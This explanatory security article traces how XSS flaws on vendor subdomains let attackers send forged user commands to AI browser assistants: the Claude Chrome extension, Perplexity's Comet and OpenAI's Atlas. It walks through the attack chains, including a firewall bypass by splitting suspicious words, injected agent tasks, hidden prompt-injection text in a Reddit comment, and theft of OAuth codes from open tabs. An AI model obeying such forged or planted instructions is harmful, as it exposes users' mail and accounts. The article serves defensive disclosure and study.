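# Cross-site scripting on a trusted subdomain as a route to prompt injection in AI assistants

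## How web pages, extensions and AI assistants exchange messages

Some AI assistants that operate a web browser accept commands from pages on their maker's websites. If an assistant accepts commands from all of its maker's subdomains, an attacker who can run code on any of them can send it an instruction that it treats as the user's. *ShadowPrompt*, by the security firm Koi Security, describes such an attack on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The firm reported the attack to Anthropic in December 2025.

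Understanding the attack mostly requires knowledge of ordinary web security, much of which predates AI assistants.

### Origins and subdomains

A user may have a mailbox open in one browser tab and a bank account in another. If nothing kept sites apart, a single compromised script could expose everything in the user's browser, according to web.dev's *Same-origin policy*, a Google guide for web developers. Browsers therefore give every page an origin, which is the combination of scheme (`http` or `https`), host (such as `example.com`) and port (a number, by default 443 for `https`). Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin generally cannot read a page from another. In an example from W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a script from the `http` version of a site cannot access even the `https` version, because the scheme and port differ. The policy restricts embedding less than reading,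 so a page may still display an image, or a whole page, from a different origin.

A subdomain is a host under a larger domain, such as `help.example.com` under `example.com`, and has its own origin. Browsers also use a looser grouping, the "site", which is defined by the scheme and the name registered directly under a public ending such as `.com`. By the definitions in web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"*, `https://example.com` and `https://help.example.com` are different origins but belong to the same site. `https://example.org` is a separate origin on a separate site, and anyone might own it.

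The difference matters when a program has to decide whose messages to accept. Programs usually do this with an origin allowlist, a list of the senders they accept. In Chrome, the entries for web pages are match patterns, which are addresses with optional wildcards. An exact entry names one host. According to an older page on Chrome for Developers, Google's documentation site for its browser, a wildcard entry such as `https://*.example.com/*` covers `example.com` and any of its subdomains.

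| Address of the sending page | Same origin as `https://example.com`? | Same site? | Does the exact entry `https://example.com/*` admit it? | Does the wildcard entry `https://*.example.com/*` admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `https://example.com/start` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `https://help.example.com` | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| `http://example.com` | No | No | No | No |
| `https://example.org` | No | No | No | No |

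The second row shows the problem. The same-origin policy prevents a script on `help.example.com` from reading pages on `example.com`, but the wildcard entry treats the two origins the same. A developer who writes the wildcard also trusts subdomains that do not exist yet, because the pattern matches every subdomain, whether it hosts a login page or a forgotten help centre that a colleague sets up next year.

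### Cross-site scripting

The same-origin policy separates code by where it came from, so an attacker can get around it by making hostile code come from a trusted site. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that allows this. A site puts text that an outsider controls into a page without first making it harmless, and the visitor's browser runs the text as part of the site because it cannot distinguish it from code the site's owner wrote.

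MITRE's *CWE-79*, the entry for XSS in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, distinguishes the forms by the path that the hostile text takes:

- In stored XSS, the server saves the text, for instance in a message forum or a database, and later includes it in pages for other visitors.
- In reflected XSS, the server copies the text straight from a request into its reply, so the attacker has to get the victim to make that request, typically by following a link.
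- In DOM-based XSS, the page's own script inserts the text while the page is open in the browser. (The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the browser's working copy of the page, which scripts can change.)

A small example, adapted from the *Cross Site Scripting (XSS) tutorial*, shows the DOM-based form. Suppose that `help.example.com` has a search page, and that the page repeats the visitor's search term in a heading:

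```
const term = new URLSearchParams(location.search).get("q");
document.querySelector("#heading").innerHTML = term;
```

The first line reads the value of `q` from the page's address, which security researchers call a source because outside data enters there. The second line assigns the value to `innerHTML`, which is a sink, an operation that can turn data into running code. Here, it can do so because the browser parses the value as HTML. If the address ends in `?q=tea`, the heading reads "tea". If it ends in `?q=<b>tea</b>`, the heading shows the word in bold, so the visitor has added HTML to the page. Bold type is harmless, but `innerHTML` also accepts elements that carry script, such as an image tag that runs JavaScript if the image fails to load. If the developer had used `textContent` instead, the browser would have shown the tags as plain characters and run nothing.

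The forms overlap, since stored or reflected text can also end up in a sink of this kind. Whichever path the text took, the attacker's JavaScript runs with the rights of `help.example.com`, so it can read that origin's pages and send requests in its name. MITRE lists among the effects of XSS requests that a site can treat as coming from a valid user. An AI assistant later makes a similar mistake, but unlike the site, it has access to the rest of the browser.

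An XSS flaw on a minor subdomain can be serious if another program grants that subdomain extra privileges. Without them, the injected code is confined to the subdomain's origin, and an attacker has little to steal from an origin that holds no accounts or private data.

### Messages between pages

Pages from different origins often need to exchange data. A shop may embed a payment form from its bank, and the form has to report that the payment went through. The shop does this with an iframe, an element that displays one web page inside another. The inner page keeps its own origin, so if `example.org` embeds a page from `help.example.com`, the outer page cannot read the inner one. But the outer page can make the iframe so small or transparent that the visitor does not notice it.

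Browsers provide the function `postMessage` for communication across this boundary. The outer page calls `postMessage` on the iframe's window and passes it some data. If the inner page has registered a listener, the browser delivers an event to it. The event's `data` field contains the content, and its `origin` field contains the sender's origin. The browser sets `origin`, so the sender cannot fake it.

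What the browser does not do is decide whether the sender is welcome. According to MDN's *Window: postMessage() method*, the reference page for the function, any window can send a message to any other in the same hierarchy of iframes, and that includes windows from hostile sites. The check belongs to the receiver and takes one line:

```
if (event.origin !== "https://example.com") return;
```

Leaving out the origin check can create an XSS flaw. Suppose a page on `help.example.com` has a listener that writes any greeting it receives into the page through `innerHTML`, and the developer expected greetings only from `example.com`. An attacker builds a page on `example.org` that embeds the help page in an iframe and sends it a "greeting" containing script. When a visitor simply opens the attacker's page, the listener writes the greeting into the help page without checking `event.origin`, and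 the script runs as `help.example.com`.

The sender can use the `targetOrigin` argument to specify which origin should receive a message, and the browser won't deliver it if the receiving window shows a page from a different origin. This keeps secrets from leaking to the wrong recipient, but it doesn't protect the recipient from messages sent by an unexpected page.

A receiver that correctly checks a message's origin can still be attacked. The HTML Standard, in WHATWG's *Cross-document messaging*, advises developers to check the format of the data as well as the origin, because an XSS flaw in the permitted sender could otherwise let an attack spread to the receiver. The `origin` field identifies the site under which a script ran. This is normally a good guide to who wrote the script, but not after an XSS attack, because the attacker's script runs under the trusted site's origin.

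### Messages from a page to an extension

A browser extension is a program that the user adds to the browser. It can have permissions that no web page has, such as reading and changing pages on every site the user visits. A file called the manifest declares these permissions and specifies which web pages may send messages to the extension.

According to Chrome for Developers, an extension without an `externally_connectable` entry in its manifest accepts messages from other extensions but not from web pages. To allow messages from web pages, the developer adds the entry with a `matches` list of address patterns. Chrome rejects patterns as broad as `*.com` but accepts a wildcard for every subdomain of one domain. Google's own pages disagree on whether `<all_urls>`, the pattern for all addresses, is permitted. The sample entry in *Message passing*, Chrome for Developers' guide to the messaging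 functions, is `https://*.example.com/*`. The guide warns about XSS inside the extension in its security section, but it has no warning about the pages that a subdomain wildcard lets in.

Once the entry is in place, a script on a matching page can send a message by calling `chrome.runtime.sendMessage` with the extension's ID and the message. The ID is a 32-letter string that is the same for every user who installed the extension from Chrome's store, so it is not secret. If the page's address matches the list, Chrome passes the message to the extension's listener for external messages, `onMessageExternal`. The listener receives the message along with an object called `sender` and a function for sending a reply. The extension's code can then compare the sender with a stricter list, or it can act on the message's content without checking the sender.

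So the message passes two gates. The browser enforces the manifest's list. Any narrower rule exists only if the developer wrote one into the listener, with the help of the details that Chrome supplies in `sender`. Chrome for Developers' *chrome.runtime*, the reference for these functions, lists among them:

- `origin`, the origin of the page or frame that sent the message;
- `url`, its full address;
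- `frameId`, which is 0 for the main page in a tab and positive for a page in an iframe;
- `id`, the ID of the sending extension, if the sender was an extension.

The list also shows that a page inside an iframe can send such a message, which the later attacks depend on. Google specifies that `url` and `origin` then give the address and origin of the iframe, not those of the page around it. (A page in a sandboxed iframe, which the embedding page has put under extra restrictions, may instead have an "opaque" origin that matches no site.) If a page on `example.org` embeds `help.example.com`, and a script inside the iframe calls `sendMessage`, the extension receives a message from `https://help.example.com`. Nothing in `origin` or `url` shows that the user was looking at `example.org`. A developer can refuse embedded pages by testing `frameId`, but must remember to add that check. Koi Security's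 demonstration used this arrangement, with an invisible iframe.

`sender` identifies the page a message came from, but not the script within that page. In *Externally connectable and sanitize senders*, a discussion on Google's forum for extension developers, Skenderovic (2026) asked how an extension could recognise messages from a script it had placed in a page's main JavaScript environment. Oliver Dunk, of Chrome's extensions team, replied that Chrome could not mark them because the page's own scripts run in the same environment, which makes messages from the two indistinguishable. He advised treating such messages as untrusted. Skenderovic's case did not concern AI, but the answer also applies to injected code. If an attacker's script runs in a page on `help.example.com` through an XSS flaw, the extension cannot distinguish that script's messages from those sent by the site owner's script.

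Chrome and Safari let web pages send messages directly to extensions, but Firefox does not, according to MDN's *externally_connectable*. Extensions can also receive information from pages indirectly through content scripts, which are scripts that an extension runs inside web pages and that can pass on what they find there. Google's guide advises developers to assume that an attacker might have crafted any message from a content script, and to limit the privileged actions that such a message can trigger. The same precautions would be sound for messages that pages send directly.

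### What reaches the model

A hostile message to an ordinary extension can only trigger the commands that its developer provided. If the extension opens addresses in an editor, for example, the worst outcome is that it opens a bad address. A browser assistant, however, may have a command that tells it to follow whatever instructions are in the message, so an attacker can request nearly anything.

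Such an assistant consists of a language model and a program that carries out the model's instructions in the browser. When the user types a request, the model replies with an action, such as opening a page or clicking a button. The program performs the action and returns the result, often the text of the page or a screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Koi Security describes the Claude extension, which had more than three million users, as able to navigate pages, read their content, run JavaScript and interact with websites for the user. It does this in the user's own browser, with the user already logged in. The same-origin policy keeps a script on one site from reading the mailbox on another, but an assistant with permission to work on both can read the mailbox and then enter what it found into a form on the other site.

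The model receives text from several parties, and the software that assembles its input usually labels each piece with a role. The maker's standing instructions have one role, the user's messages have another, and web page content typically has a third, as the result of an action the model requested. Makers train their models to act on the user's messages and to treat page content as information. This separation is much weaker than the one between origins. The browser enforces the same-origin policy in code, whereas a model processes all the roles as one sequence of text, and its trained behavior of following the labels can fail.

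Indirect prompt injection exploits that habit. Suppose a user asks the assistant to compare kettle prices, and one shop's page contains a sentence, in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to open the user's mailbox and forward the latest message to some address. When the assistant reads the page, the sentence enters the model's input along with the prices. It is correctly labelled as page content, so the attack works only if the model follows it anyway. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in any website, just a place to put text that an assistant is likely to read, but has to wait until a user sends the assistant there.

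A forged user message reaches the model through a channel that the maker reserved for the user, or for pages allowed to send messages on the user's behalf, so the software presents the attacker's instruction as the user's request. Oren Yomtov, the Koi researcher behind ShadowPrompt, told The Hacker News (2026) that sites could inject prompts "as if the user wrote them". Because the text is mislabelled before it reaches the model, a model that strictly followed the rule "obey the user and not the page" would obey the attacker. The model can still refuse a request because of what it asks for, as it might if the real user had typed it. The attacker also doesn't have to wait for the user to start a task, because the forged message starts one.

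In the model's input, the Claude extension probably labelled such a prompt as coming from the user. Koi Security report that the prompt appeared in the assistant's sidebar as a user request and that Claude carried it out with the trust it gives the user. They do not reproduce the raw input, so the label is partly an inference from these two observations.

An attacker can use the same XSS flaw to carry out an indirect prompt injection or to forge a user message. In the first attack, the attacker changes the visible text of a help page and waits for an assistant to read it. In the second, the injected script calls `sendMessage`, which produces a forged user message if the extension's allowlist admits that subdomain and its listener forwards the text as a request. The listener is the last point at which the forged message could be distinguished from a real one.

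## 2005 to 2024: what was known about cross-site scripting and trusted subdomains

The weaknesses behind the attacks on AI assistants were all already known. Years before Claude's Chrome extension appeared, security researchers had measured how often popular websites contain DOM-based XSS and how often their pages accept messages without checking the sender. They had also found extensions that gave web pages access to the user's files and programs.

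### DOM-based XSS

Amit Klein gave DOM-based XSS its name in 2005, when most descriptions of XSS still assumed that a server had to send the hostile text back to the browser. Klein (2005), in *DOM based Cross Site Scripting, or XSS of the Third Kind*, described a welcome page that breaks this assumption. Its script looks for `name=` in the page's own address and writes whatever follows into the page. The server sends every visitor the same harmless file, but an attacker can put a script where the name should be, even after a `#`:

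```
https://help.example.com/welcome.html#name=<script>...</script>
```

Browsers do not send the part of a URL after `#`, called the fragment, to the server, but scripts on the page can read it. In a message to a security mailing list, Amit Klein (2007) called attacks that use the fragment "impossible to detect on server". A company that monitors only traffic to its servers can therefore miss such an attack through one of its own subdomains.

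Many people nevertheless regarded the flaw as a fringe problem. *25 Million Flows Later* (Lekies, Stock and Johns, 2013) measured how common it was, using a Chromium browser modified to label every character of text with its source, such as the page's address. The browser reported each case in which labelled text reached a sink. A second program then wrote an attack to fit the code around the sink and ran it, so the count includes only flaws for which an attack worked.

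The study covered the 5,000 most visited sites, following links one level down from their front pages, for a total of 504,275 pages. From more than 24 million recorded flows, the researchers selected 181,238 attacks to test, and 69,987 worked. Many of these exploited the same code on different pages. Removing the duplicates left 6,167 flaws on 480 sites, or 9.6% of the sites sampled.

The true share was probably higher. The crawl stayed close to the front pages, and the tests left out text that arrived by `postMessage` or that the browser had stored earlier, because an attacker cannot always control it. The browser recorded more than 480,000 flows from `postMessage` into sinks that parse HTML or run JavaScript, but the researchers tested none of them. Some may have been safe, because the code in between can clean the text or check the sender.

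Later scans also found the flaw on popular sites. *DexterJS*, a testing tool, found 820 flaws on 89 domains in a scan of the top 1,000 sites. *Talking About My Generation* (Bensalim, Klein and colleagues, 2021) confirmed 7,199 exploitable flows on 711 domains in a study of the top 100,000. That rate, less than 1%, is about a tenth of the earlier ones. The drop does not show that websites had become safer, because the 2021 study followed only text that passed from the address into a page's HTML, and most of its sites were less popular than those in the earlier samples.

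When a program trusts a whole domain, whether any page under that domain has an XSS flaw matters more than the rate per site. A company with hundreds of subdomains has to keep every page on them free of XSS, including pages whose code it did not write.

### Receivers that do not check the sender

For *The Postman Always Rings Twice* (2013), Son and Shmatikov wrote a Chrome extension that recorded the code of every `postMessage` receiver a page registered. They ran it on 16,115 pages from 10,121 hosts, starting from the front pages of the 10,000 most visited sites, and found receivers on 2,245 hosts. Many sites load the same third-party scripts, so these receivers contained only 136 distinct pieces of code. Of those, 65 did not check the sender's origin and another 14 checked it incorrectly.

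A missing check is harmless if the message can only change the height of a window. Son and Shmatikov therefore counted a receiver as exploitable only if an attacker could use it to run a script, or to read or change cookies or other stored data. They found 13 such receivers on 84 hosts, less than 1% of the hosts they visited. They visited pages automatically, without clicking anything, so they could have missed receivers that a page registers only after a user acts.

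One of the faulty checks came from a company called JumpTime, whose script ran on `people.com` and other sites. The script compared the sender's origin with this pattern:

```
/jumptime\.com(:[0-9])?$/
```

The developer meant to admit JumpTime's own hosts, but the pattern only requires the name to end in `jumptime.com`, so it also admits `eviljumptime.com`, a different domain. Once a message passed the check, the receiver loaded a script from whatever address the message contained. To demonstrate the flaw, Son and Shmatikov replaced the front page of `people.com` with a conference announcement and photographs of themselves.

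By 2020 there were too many receivers to read by hand. For *PMForce*, Steffens and Stock (2020) visited the 100,000 most popular sites, with up to ten further pages on each, and collected 27,499 receivers. Their tool forced each receiver through its branches to find paths that led to a sink. It then worked out which message would satisfy the conditions along such a path and ran the receiver with it to see whether the attack succeeded.

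The tool confirmed 111 exploitable receivers on 379 sites, about 0.4% of the sample. On 219 of those sites, the receiver did not check the origin, so any website could attack it. These too are minimum figures, because the crawler could not log in and the analysis failed on 42 of the 252 distinct receivers with a suspicious path.

One of the flawed receivers belonged to a bot-protection service, which showed a CAPTCHA page to visitors it flagged as possible bots. The page accepted messages from any origin and used them to set cookies for the protected site. The later ShadowPrompt attack on Claude's extension also began on a CAPTCHA page.

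The remaining 160 sites had receivers that checked the origin. Steffens and Stock examined the 32 receivers involved and judged 24 of the checks to be strict, a clear improvement on 2013. Of these, 19 compared the sender's origin with a fixed list, while five accepted any subdomain of a given domain. All 24 block an attacker who controls only an unrelated website. But an attacker can get past the five by finding XSS on any subdomain of the accepted domain, and past the other 19 by finding it on a listed origin.

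The web-security company Detectify had already warned developers of this in its guide *The pitfalls of postMessage* (2016). In *Careful Who You Trust*, Meiser, Laperdrix and Stock (2021) mapped which of the top 5,000 sites trusted one another's messages, to estimate the damage that existing XSS flaws could do beyond the sites that contained them.

### Attackers on a related subdomain

Attackers can also gain control of a trusted subdomain without XSS. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues, 2020) studies the "related-domain attacker", who controls one host under a domain and uses it to attack another. Such an attacker can often take over a host that its owner has abandoned.

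A company might rent an online shop from a hosting service and point `shop.example.com` to it. If the company later cancels the shop, it may forget to delete the DNS record that directs the name to the service. If the service does not check who owns the name, an attacker can open an account there and claim it. The attacker's pages then appear under `shop.example.com`, and an allowlist that includes `*.example.com` accepts them.

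Squarcina and colleagues listed about 26 million subdomains of 50,000 popular domains and found 1,520 that an attacker could take over, mostly because of cancelled services. These subdomains belonged to 887 sites, or 1.8% of the sample, including `cnn.com` and `harvard.edu`. Among domains with more than 50,000 subdomains, about 15% were affected. The researchers name XSS as another way to exploit a subdomain but did not scan for it, so the number of sites with an exploitable subdomain was probably higher than 887.

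An attacker who has only XSS can do less than one who has taken over the host, because the injected script cannot change the server's settings or upload files to it. But the script can send messages, which may be enough to attack an extension's message interface.

The researchers also measured how much a foothold on a subdomain helped an attacker against the rest of the site. It often exposed session cookies, which keep a user logged in. It also helped against sites that let their own subdomains read their replies through CORS, the mechanism a server uses to grant other origins that access. Squarcina and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which 84,000 of 480,000 domains trusted all their subdomains in this way.

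The researchers measured no extra gain, though, for an attacker on a subdomain against `postMessage` receivers. The few exploitable pages in their sample were open to every website anyway, and the other sites either named individual origins or had no dangerous receiver. So developers did not trust subdomains everywhere by habit. The researchers suggest that the interface's design contributed to this, since `postMessage` gives the receiver the sender's exact origin rather than its site. The study did not cover Chrome extensions, whose manifests take address patterns, so it cannot show how common subdomain wildcards were there.

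### Extensions that lend their powers to web pages

An extension can mistakenly use its wider permissions on behalf of a web page that lacks them. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy.

Dolière Francis Somé looked for extensions with this problem in *EmPoWeb* (2019). He ran an automated analysis on the code of 78,315 extensions for Chrome, Firefox and Opera, then reviewed by hand the 3,996 it flagged as suspicious. Web pages could exploit 197 extensions, about 0.25% of all those analyzed. Depending on the extension, a page could read the user's data on other sites, obtain cookies or browsing history, or save files on the computer. The count excludes any vulnerable extensions that the automated analysis missed. In *DoubleX* (2021), Fass, Somé and colleagues used a different analysis tool and demonstrated attacks on 184 extensions.

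A small percentage can still affect many people, because one popular extension may have millions of users.

### Cisco WebEx, 2017

Cisco's WebEx extension for Chrome had about 20 million users when Tavis Ormandy examined it in January 2017. Ormandy worked for Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws. The extension started the WebEx meeting program on the user's computer when the user joined a video conference from a web page. It did this through native messaging, a browser feature that lets an extension exchange data with a program outside the browser.

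The extension recognised a meeting page by a long, fixed string in the page's address. The string was in the extension's manifest, which anyone could read, and the extension did not require the page to be on a Cisco domain. The attack therefore went as follows:

1. The attacker put a page with the string in its address on an ordinary website. The page could sit in an iframe, so the visitor did not have to notice anything.
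2. When the victim opened the website, the page sent the extension a message in the format that WebEx used to start a meeting.
3. The extension passed the message to the program on the victim's computer.
4. The message named a software library and a function in it, and the program called that function. One of the libraries that came with WebEx had a function for running any system command.

Ormandy's demonstration opened the Windows calculator, the customary harmless proof that an attacker can run programs.

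Within days, Cisco released an update that limited the special address to `webex.com` and its subdomains. This kept out ordinary websites, but Ormandy pointed out that any XSS flaw on `webex.com` would still let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. The injected script would run on a page that the extension accepted, and the rest of the attack would work as before.

Cisco's later updates also restricted which libraries and functions a message could name. In July 2017, Ormandy and another researcher, Cris Neckar, reported a way around those restrictions, and Cisco fixed the extension again.

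### Opera's My Flow, 2024

In the WebEx case, XSS on the trusted domain was a possibility. In January 2024 the security company Guardio published a case it called MyFlaw, in which an attacker could actually use a neglected page on a trusted host.

My Flow is a feature of the Opera browser for sending notes and files between a user's phone and computer. It looks like a chat, and each file has a link that opens it directly on the computer. Web pages cannot normally open files this way, so an extension that came with Opera did it for them. The extension's `externally_connectable` entry let pages under `*.flow.opera.com` and a test domain that Opera also controlled connect to it.

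Guardio searched public records of scanned web pages and found an old version of the My Flow page still online at `web.flow.opera.com`. The page had no content security policy, a set of rules that limits which scripts a page may run. It also loaded a script file without checking that the file was unchanged.

The user first had to install the attacker's browser extension, which opened the forgotten page and replaced the script that the page loaded with its own code. Because this code ran in a page on `web.flow.opera.com`, Opera's built-in extension accepted its messages. The code then posed as the user's phone, paired itself with the computer, and sent a malicious file. A click anywhere on the page opened the file, and the program in it ran outside the browser's protections. Guardio reported the problem to Opera in November 2023, and Opera fixed it five days later.

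MyFlaw requires a malicious extension, which makes it weaker than an XSS attack, where the victim may only have to open a link. Guardio did not show that an ordinary website could inject code into the old page. But Opera's built-in extension gave a page that Opera had forgotten the same access as the current one, and a remote attacker would have needed that same mistake.

### From fixed commands to ordinary language

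After WebEx and My Flow, it was predictable that a company that let only pages on its own domain use a privileged program would have to secure every page on that domain. The flaws found in the AI browsers Comet and Atlas in 2025 raised the same problem for programs that can act for a user across many websites.

A message to WebEx had to name a function that existed on the computer, so Cisco could list the permitted functions and refuse the rest. Ormandy and Neckar showed that the list had a gap, but it still added a second barrier after the check on the sender. Such a barrier is hard to build for an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language. A user might normally ask it to "Summarise my latest emails", but the same request is just as useful to an attacker, so a list of permitted sentences would either let both through or block legitimate requests. Checking the format doesn't help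 much, because a forged request has the same format as a real one. The maker can still limit what the assistant may do, or make it ask the user first, but these limits also apply to the real user's requests.

An attacker who can send requests to an AI assistant also needs less technical knowledge, because they only have to describe the result they want and the model determines the steps. Ormandy had to find a suitable function in the files that came with WebEx, and Guardio had to work out how My Flow paired a phone with a computer.

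WebEx always called the function that the message named, but a language model may refuse the request, misunderstand it or fail halfway through. An attacker who can send messages to an assistant may therefore still be unable to complete a particular theft.

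## 2025: cross-site scripting reaches the agents in Comet and Atlas

In 2025 the security company Hacktron attacked two AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, through XSS flaws on their makers' subdomains. In both browsers, a script on the flawed subdomain could open tabs and spy on what the user had open. In Comet it could also give the AI agent a task in ordinary language, which Hacktron tried and failed to do in Atlas.

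### How a web page controls Comet

Comet uses the code of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Its assistant appears in a panel beside the page. The panel is itself a web page, which Comet loads from `www.perplexity.ai`, while the language model runs on Perplexity's servers. According to Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, an undated analysis of the browser's design, a request travels as follows:

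1. The user types a request into the panel, which sends it to Perplexity's servers.
2. The model decides how to respond. If it needs to operate the browser, the servers send a task back to the panel.
3. The panel forwards the task to one of Comet's built-in extensions, using Chrome's ordinary messaging functions.
4. The extension opens its own connection to the servers. Through it, the model requests individual actions, such as a click or the text of a page, and the extension performs them.

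Step 3 works only if the extension accepts messages from a web page. The panel comes from a single host, but Hacktron's *Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025) reproduces a manifest entry, `https://*.perplexity.ai/*`, that matches every subdomain. Hacktron's researchers guessed from this entry that one XSS flaw anywhere under `perplexity.ai` would be enough, and started looking for one.

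### The logout page

The researchers listed Perplexity's subdomains, downloaded the JavaScript from several of them and ran their own scanning tool on it. One subdomain ran the forum software Discourse, so they also used the tool to look for an unknown flaw there. Before that scan finished, a researcher known as sudi found an easier target, the logout page of `fellowship.perplexity.ai`.

The link to this page had a `returnTo` parameter, which set where the visitor would go after logging out. Most web addresses start with `https:`, but browsers also accept addresses that start with `javascript:` and run the rest as code in the current page. This makes navigation a sink if an outsider can choose the address. The logout page did not block `javascript:` addresses, so an attacker could put code in the link and it would run as `fellowship.perplexity.ai`.

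Perplexity also had a web application firewall from Cloudflare, which inspects requests on their way to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. It could inspect `returnTo` because browsers send that part of the address to the server, unlike the text after `#` in Klein's 2005 example. The firewall blocked the first attempts. Another Hacktron researcher then split the suspicious words into pieces that the browser joined when it ran the code, and the firewall let the code through.

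The injected script ran on a host that matched the wildcard, so Comet's extension accepted its messages. The victim only had to open a link in Comet. Hacktron called the result universal XSS (UXSS), meaning the attacker gains access to other websites as well as the one with the flaw.

### Calling the browser's tools directly

The extension recognised several types of message. Some, such as one that closed the side panel, were of little use to an attacker, but two gave the script access to other sites.

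The first, `RUN_IDLE_TEST`, was a test function, judging by its name. It took an address and returned a snapshot of the page's full contents, which the extension obtained through Chrome's debugging interface. Hacktron tried it on `google.com`. The function also accepted `file://` addresses, which refer to files on the user's computer, so Hacktron concluded that an attacker could read those files.

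The second, `CALL_TOOL`, let a page run any of nine tools, including ones for opening tabs, taking a screenshot and fetching a page's content. Hacktron's demonstration used one call to open Gmail and another to read the page, which contained the victim's mail if the victim was logged in. The extension returned the content to the script that had requested it, and the script could then have sent it anywhere.

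In this attack, the extension was an ordinary confused deputy. Each message named a function and supplied its arguments, and the extension ran that function, much as the WebEx program did in 2017. The request never went to the language model, so Perplexity could not have prevented this attack by training the model to refuse suspicious requests.

The nine tools could open, arrange and read pages, but none could click a button or fill in a form.

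### Giving the agent a written task

A page could avoid this limit by opening a lasting connection to the extension and sending the command `startAgentFromPerplexity` with a task. The extension then passed the task to Perplexity's servers, which analyzed the page and replied with the elements to click or fill in. The extension carried out those actions.

This closely resembles steps 3 and 4 of an ordinary request as Zenity describes it, with the attacker's script in place of the panel. If the two accounts describe the same mechanism, the attacker's text replaced a task the model would normally derive from the user's request. The text was therefore a forged user message, although it entered one step later than text typed by the user. The demonstration worked without the user typing anything, so Perplexity's servers evidently did not check that a user had asked for the task.

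Hacktron's video shows the injected script reading the contents of Gmail and changing the victim's username on Perplexity. The code Hacktron published for Gmail uses direct tool calls. The agent probably changed the username, because that normally takes clicking and typing, which the nine tools could not do. Hacktron did not publish the wording of the agent's task, so it is unclear how much persuasion the model needed, if any.

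The two methods differ in who does the work:

| | Direct tool call | Written task |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sends | The name of a function and its arguments | A goal in ordinary language |
| Who works out the steps | The attacker | The model |
| What it could do in Comet | Open, arrange and read pages | Also click and type on them |
| Can the model refuse? | No, because it never receives the request | Yes |

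An attacker with access to both could combine them, for instance by letting the agent navigate an unfamiliar website and then fetching the resulting page with a tool call.

Hacktron wrote that it could open any address and make the agent perform arbitrary actions there. The demonstration supports this for a simple change on Perplexity's own site. It does not show that the agent would have made a bank transfer, for example, because the model might have refused or the bank might have asked for a second confirmation. But the part of the attack that read private pages did not depend on the model.

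Comet was already vulnerable to prompt injection without XSS. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes how the company, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant read the instructions, which were to look up the user's email address, request a one-time password from Perplexity and go to Gmail. The security company Trail of Bits audited Comet for Perplexity before the browser's wider release and found four ways to make the assistant follow such instructions. Its report, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), shows each of them sending the user's emails to an attacker's server.

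Those attacks were indirect prompt injections, which worked only after the user asked for a summary. Hacktron's attacker did not have to wait for such a request.

### What failed in Comet, and what Perplexity repaired

Hacktron also tried to run programs on the victim's computer through Chrome's privileged internal pages and by installing a malicious extension with high privileges. Neither attempt worked.

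Hacktron reported the flaw to Perplexity on 19 August 2025. Perplexity released a patch within 24 hours, and Hacktron confirmed on 21 August that it worked. Perplexity paid a $6,000 bounty, and Hacktron published the report on 24 November.

Hacktron did not explain what the patch changed. Perplexity may have repaired the logout page, removed some of the extension's commands, or both. It probably kept trusting its subdomains in general, because another company, SquareX, reported in November that Comet's built-in extensions could still communicate with all of them. In 2026, other researchers attacked Comet again through one of Perplexity's test domains.

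### Atlas opens its internal controls to OpenAI's websites

OpenAI released Atlas for macOS on 21 October 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025) warned that websites and emails might contain hidden instructions for the agent, and listed several limits on the agent. For example, it could not run code in the browser or install extensions, and it would pause on sensitive sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user was watching. These limits applied to the agent, but Hacktron found a way to use the browser's controls without it.

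Atlas, like Comet, is built on Chromium. It connected ChatGPT's web page to the browser through Mojo, Chromium's internal system for passing messages between processes, rather than through an extension. Chromium runs web pages in processes with few rights and keeps powerful functions in a separate browser process. Normally, only the browser's internal pages, such as the settings page, can use Mojo from JavaScript to call those functions.

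Hacktron reported in *Pwning OpenAI Atlas Through Exposed Browser Internals* (2 December 2025) that Atlas gave the same access to every page under `*.chatgpt.com` and `*.openai.com`. Anyone could check this by typing `Mojo` in the browser's developer console. The console showed an object on `chatgpt.com`, but on an unrelated website it showed that the name was undefined.

So OpenAI had built its own version of the wildcard entry in Comet's manifest, and Hacktron again needed one XSS flaw.

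### The flaw in the forum

This flaw took longer to find. Hacktron's scanning tool turned up nothing quickly, and the login pages had no obvious weaknesses. After reading through the code of the applications themselves, the researchers found a faulty `postMessage` receiver on OpenAI's forum. (Hacktron gave the address as `forums.openai.com`, while the official vulnerability record has `forum.openai.com`.)

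For `pushUrl`, one of several actions it handled, the receiver took a URL from the message and passed it to a sink without sanitizing it. An attacker's page could therefore run code in the forum's origin. Son and Shmatikov had found the same kind of mistake on popular websites in 2013.

The forum registered the receiver only for logged-in visitors, and many Atlas users would never have visited the forum. Hacktron got around this with a second flaw on the same site, login CSRF (cross-site request forgery), which lets an attacker's page log the visitor's browser in without the visitor's permission. The login link expired after a short time, so the attacker needed a program to keep creating new ones.

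### Reading sign-in codes from the tabs

To find out what their script could do, the researchers used Atlas normally and recorded the calls that ChatGPT's page made to the browser. They found ten tools, which a script could use to open, close and navigate tabs, search the browsing history, add bookmarks and change preferences. One tool, `list_tabs`, returned the address of every open tab.

A web page's address can contain a code that gives access to an account. Many websites use a standard called OAuth to let users connect an account from another service. When a user connects GitHub, where programmers store their source code, to ChatGPT, GitHub sends the browser back to ChatGPT at an address that includes a temporary code. ChatGPT exchanges this code for access to the user's GitHub data. The exchange relies on the same-origin policy to keep other websites from reading the address.

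Hacktron's demonstration put the pieces together as follows:

1. The victim opened the attacker's page in Atlas.
2. The page logged the victim's browser in to OpenAI's forum.
3. The page sent the forum a message with code in it, and the faulty receiver ran the code.
4. The injected script, now running under an OpenAI origin, called `list_tabs` over and over, so it saw each address as the browser opened it.
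5. The script started a GitHub sign-in. When the address with the code appeared in the list, the script copied it.
6. The attacker used the code to get into the victim's repositories, the folders in which GitHub keeps a project's files.

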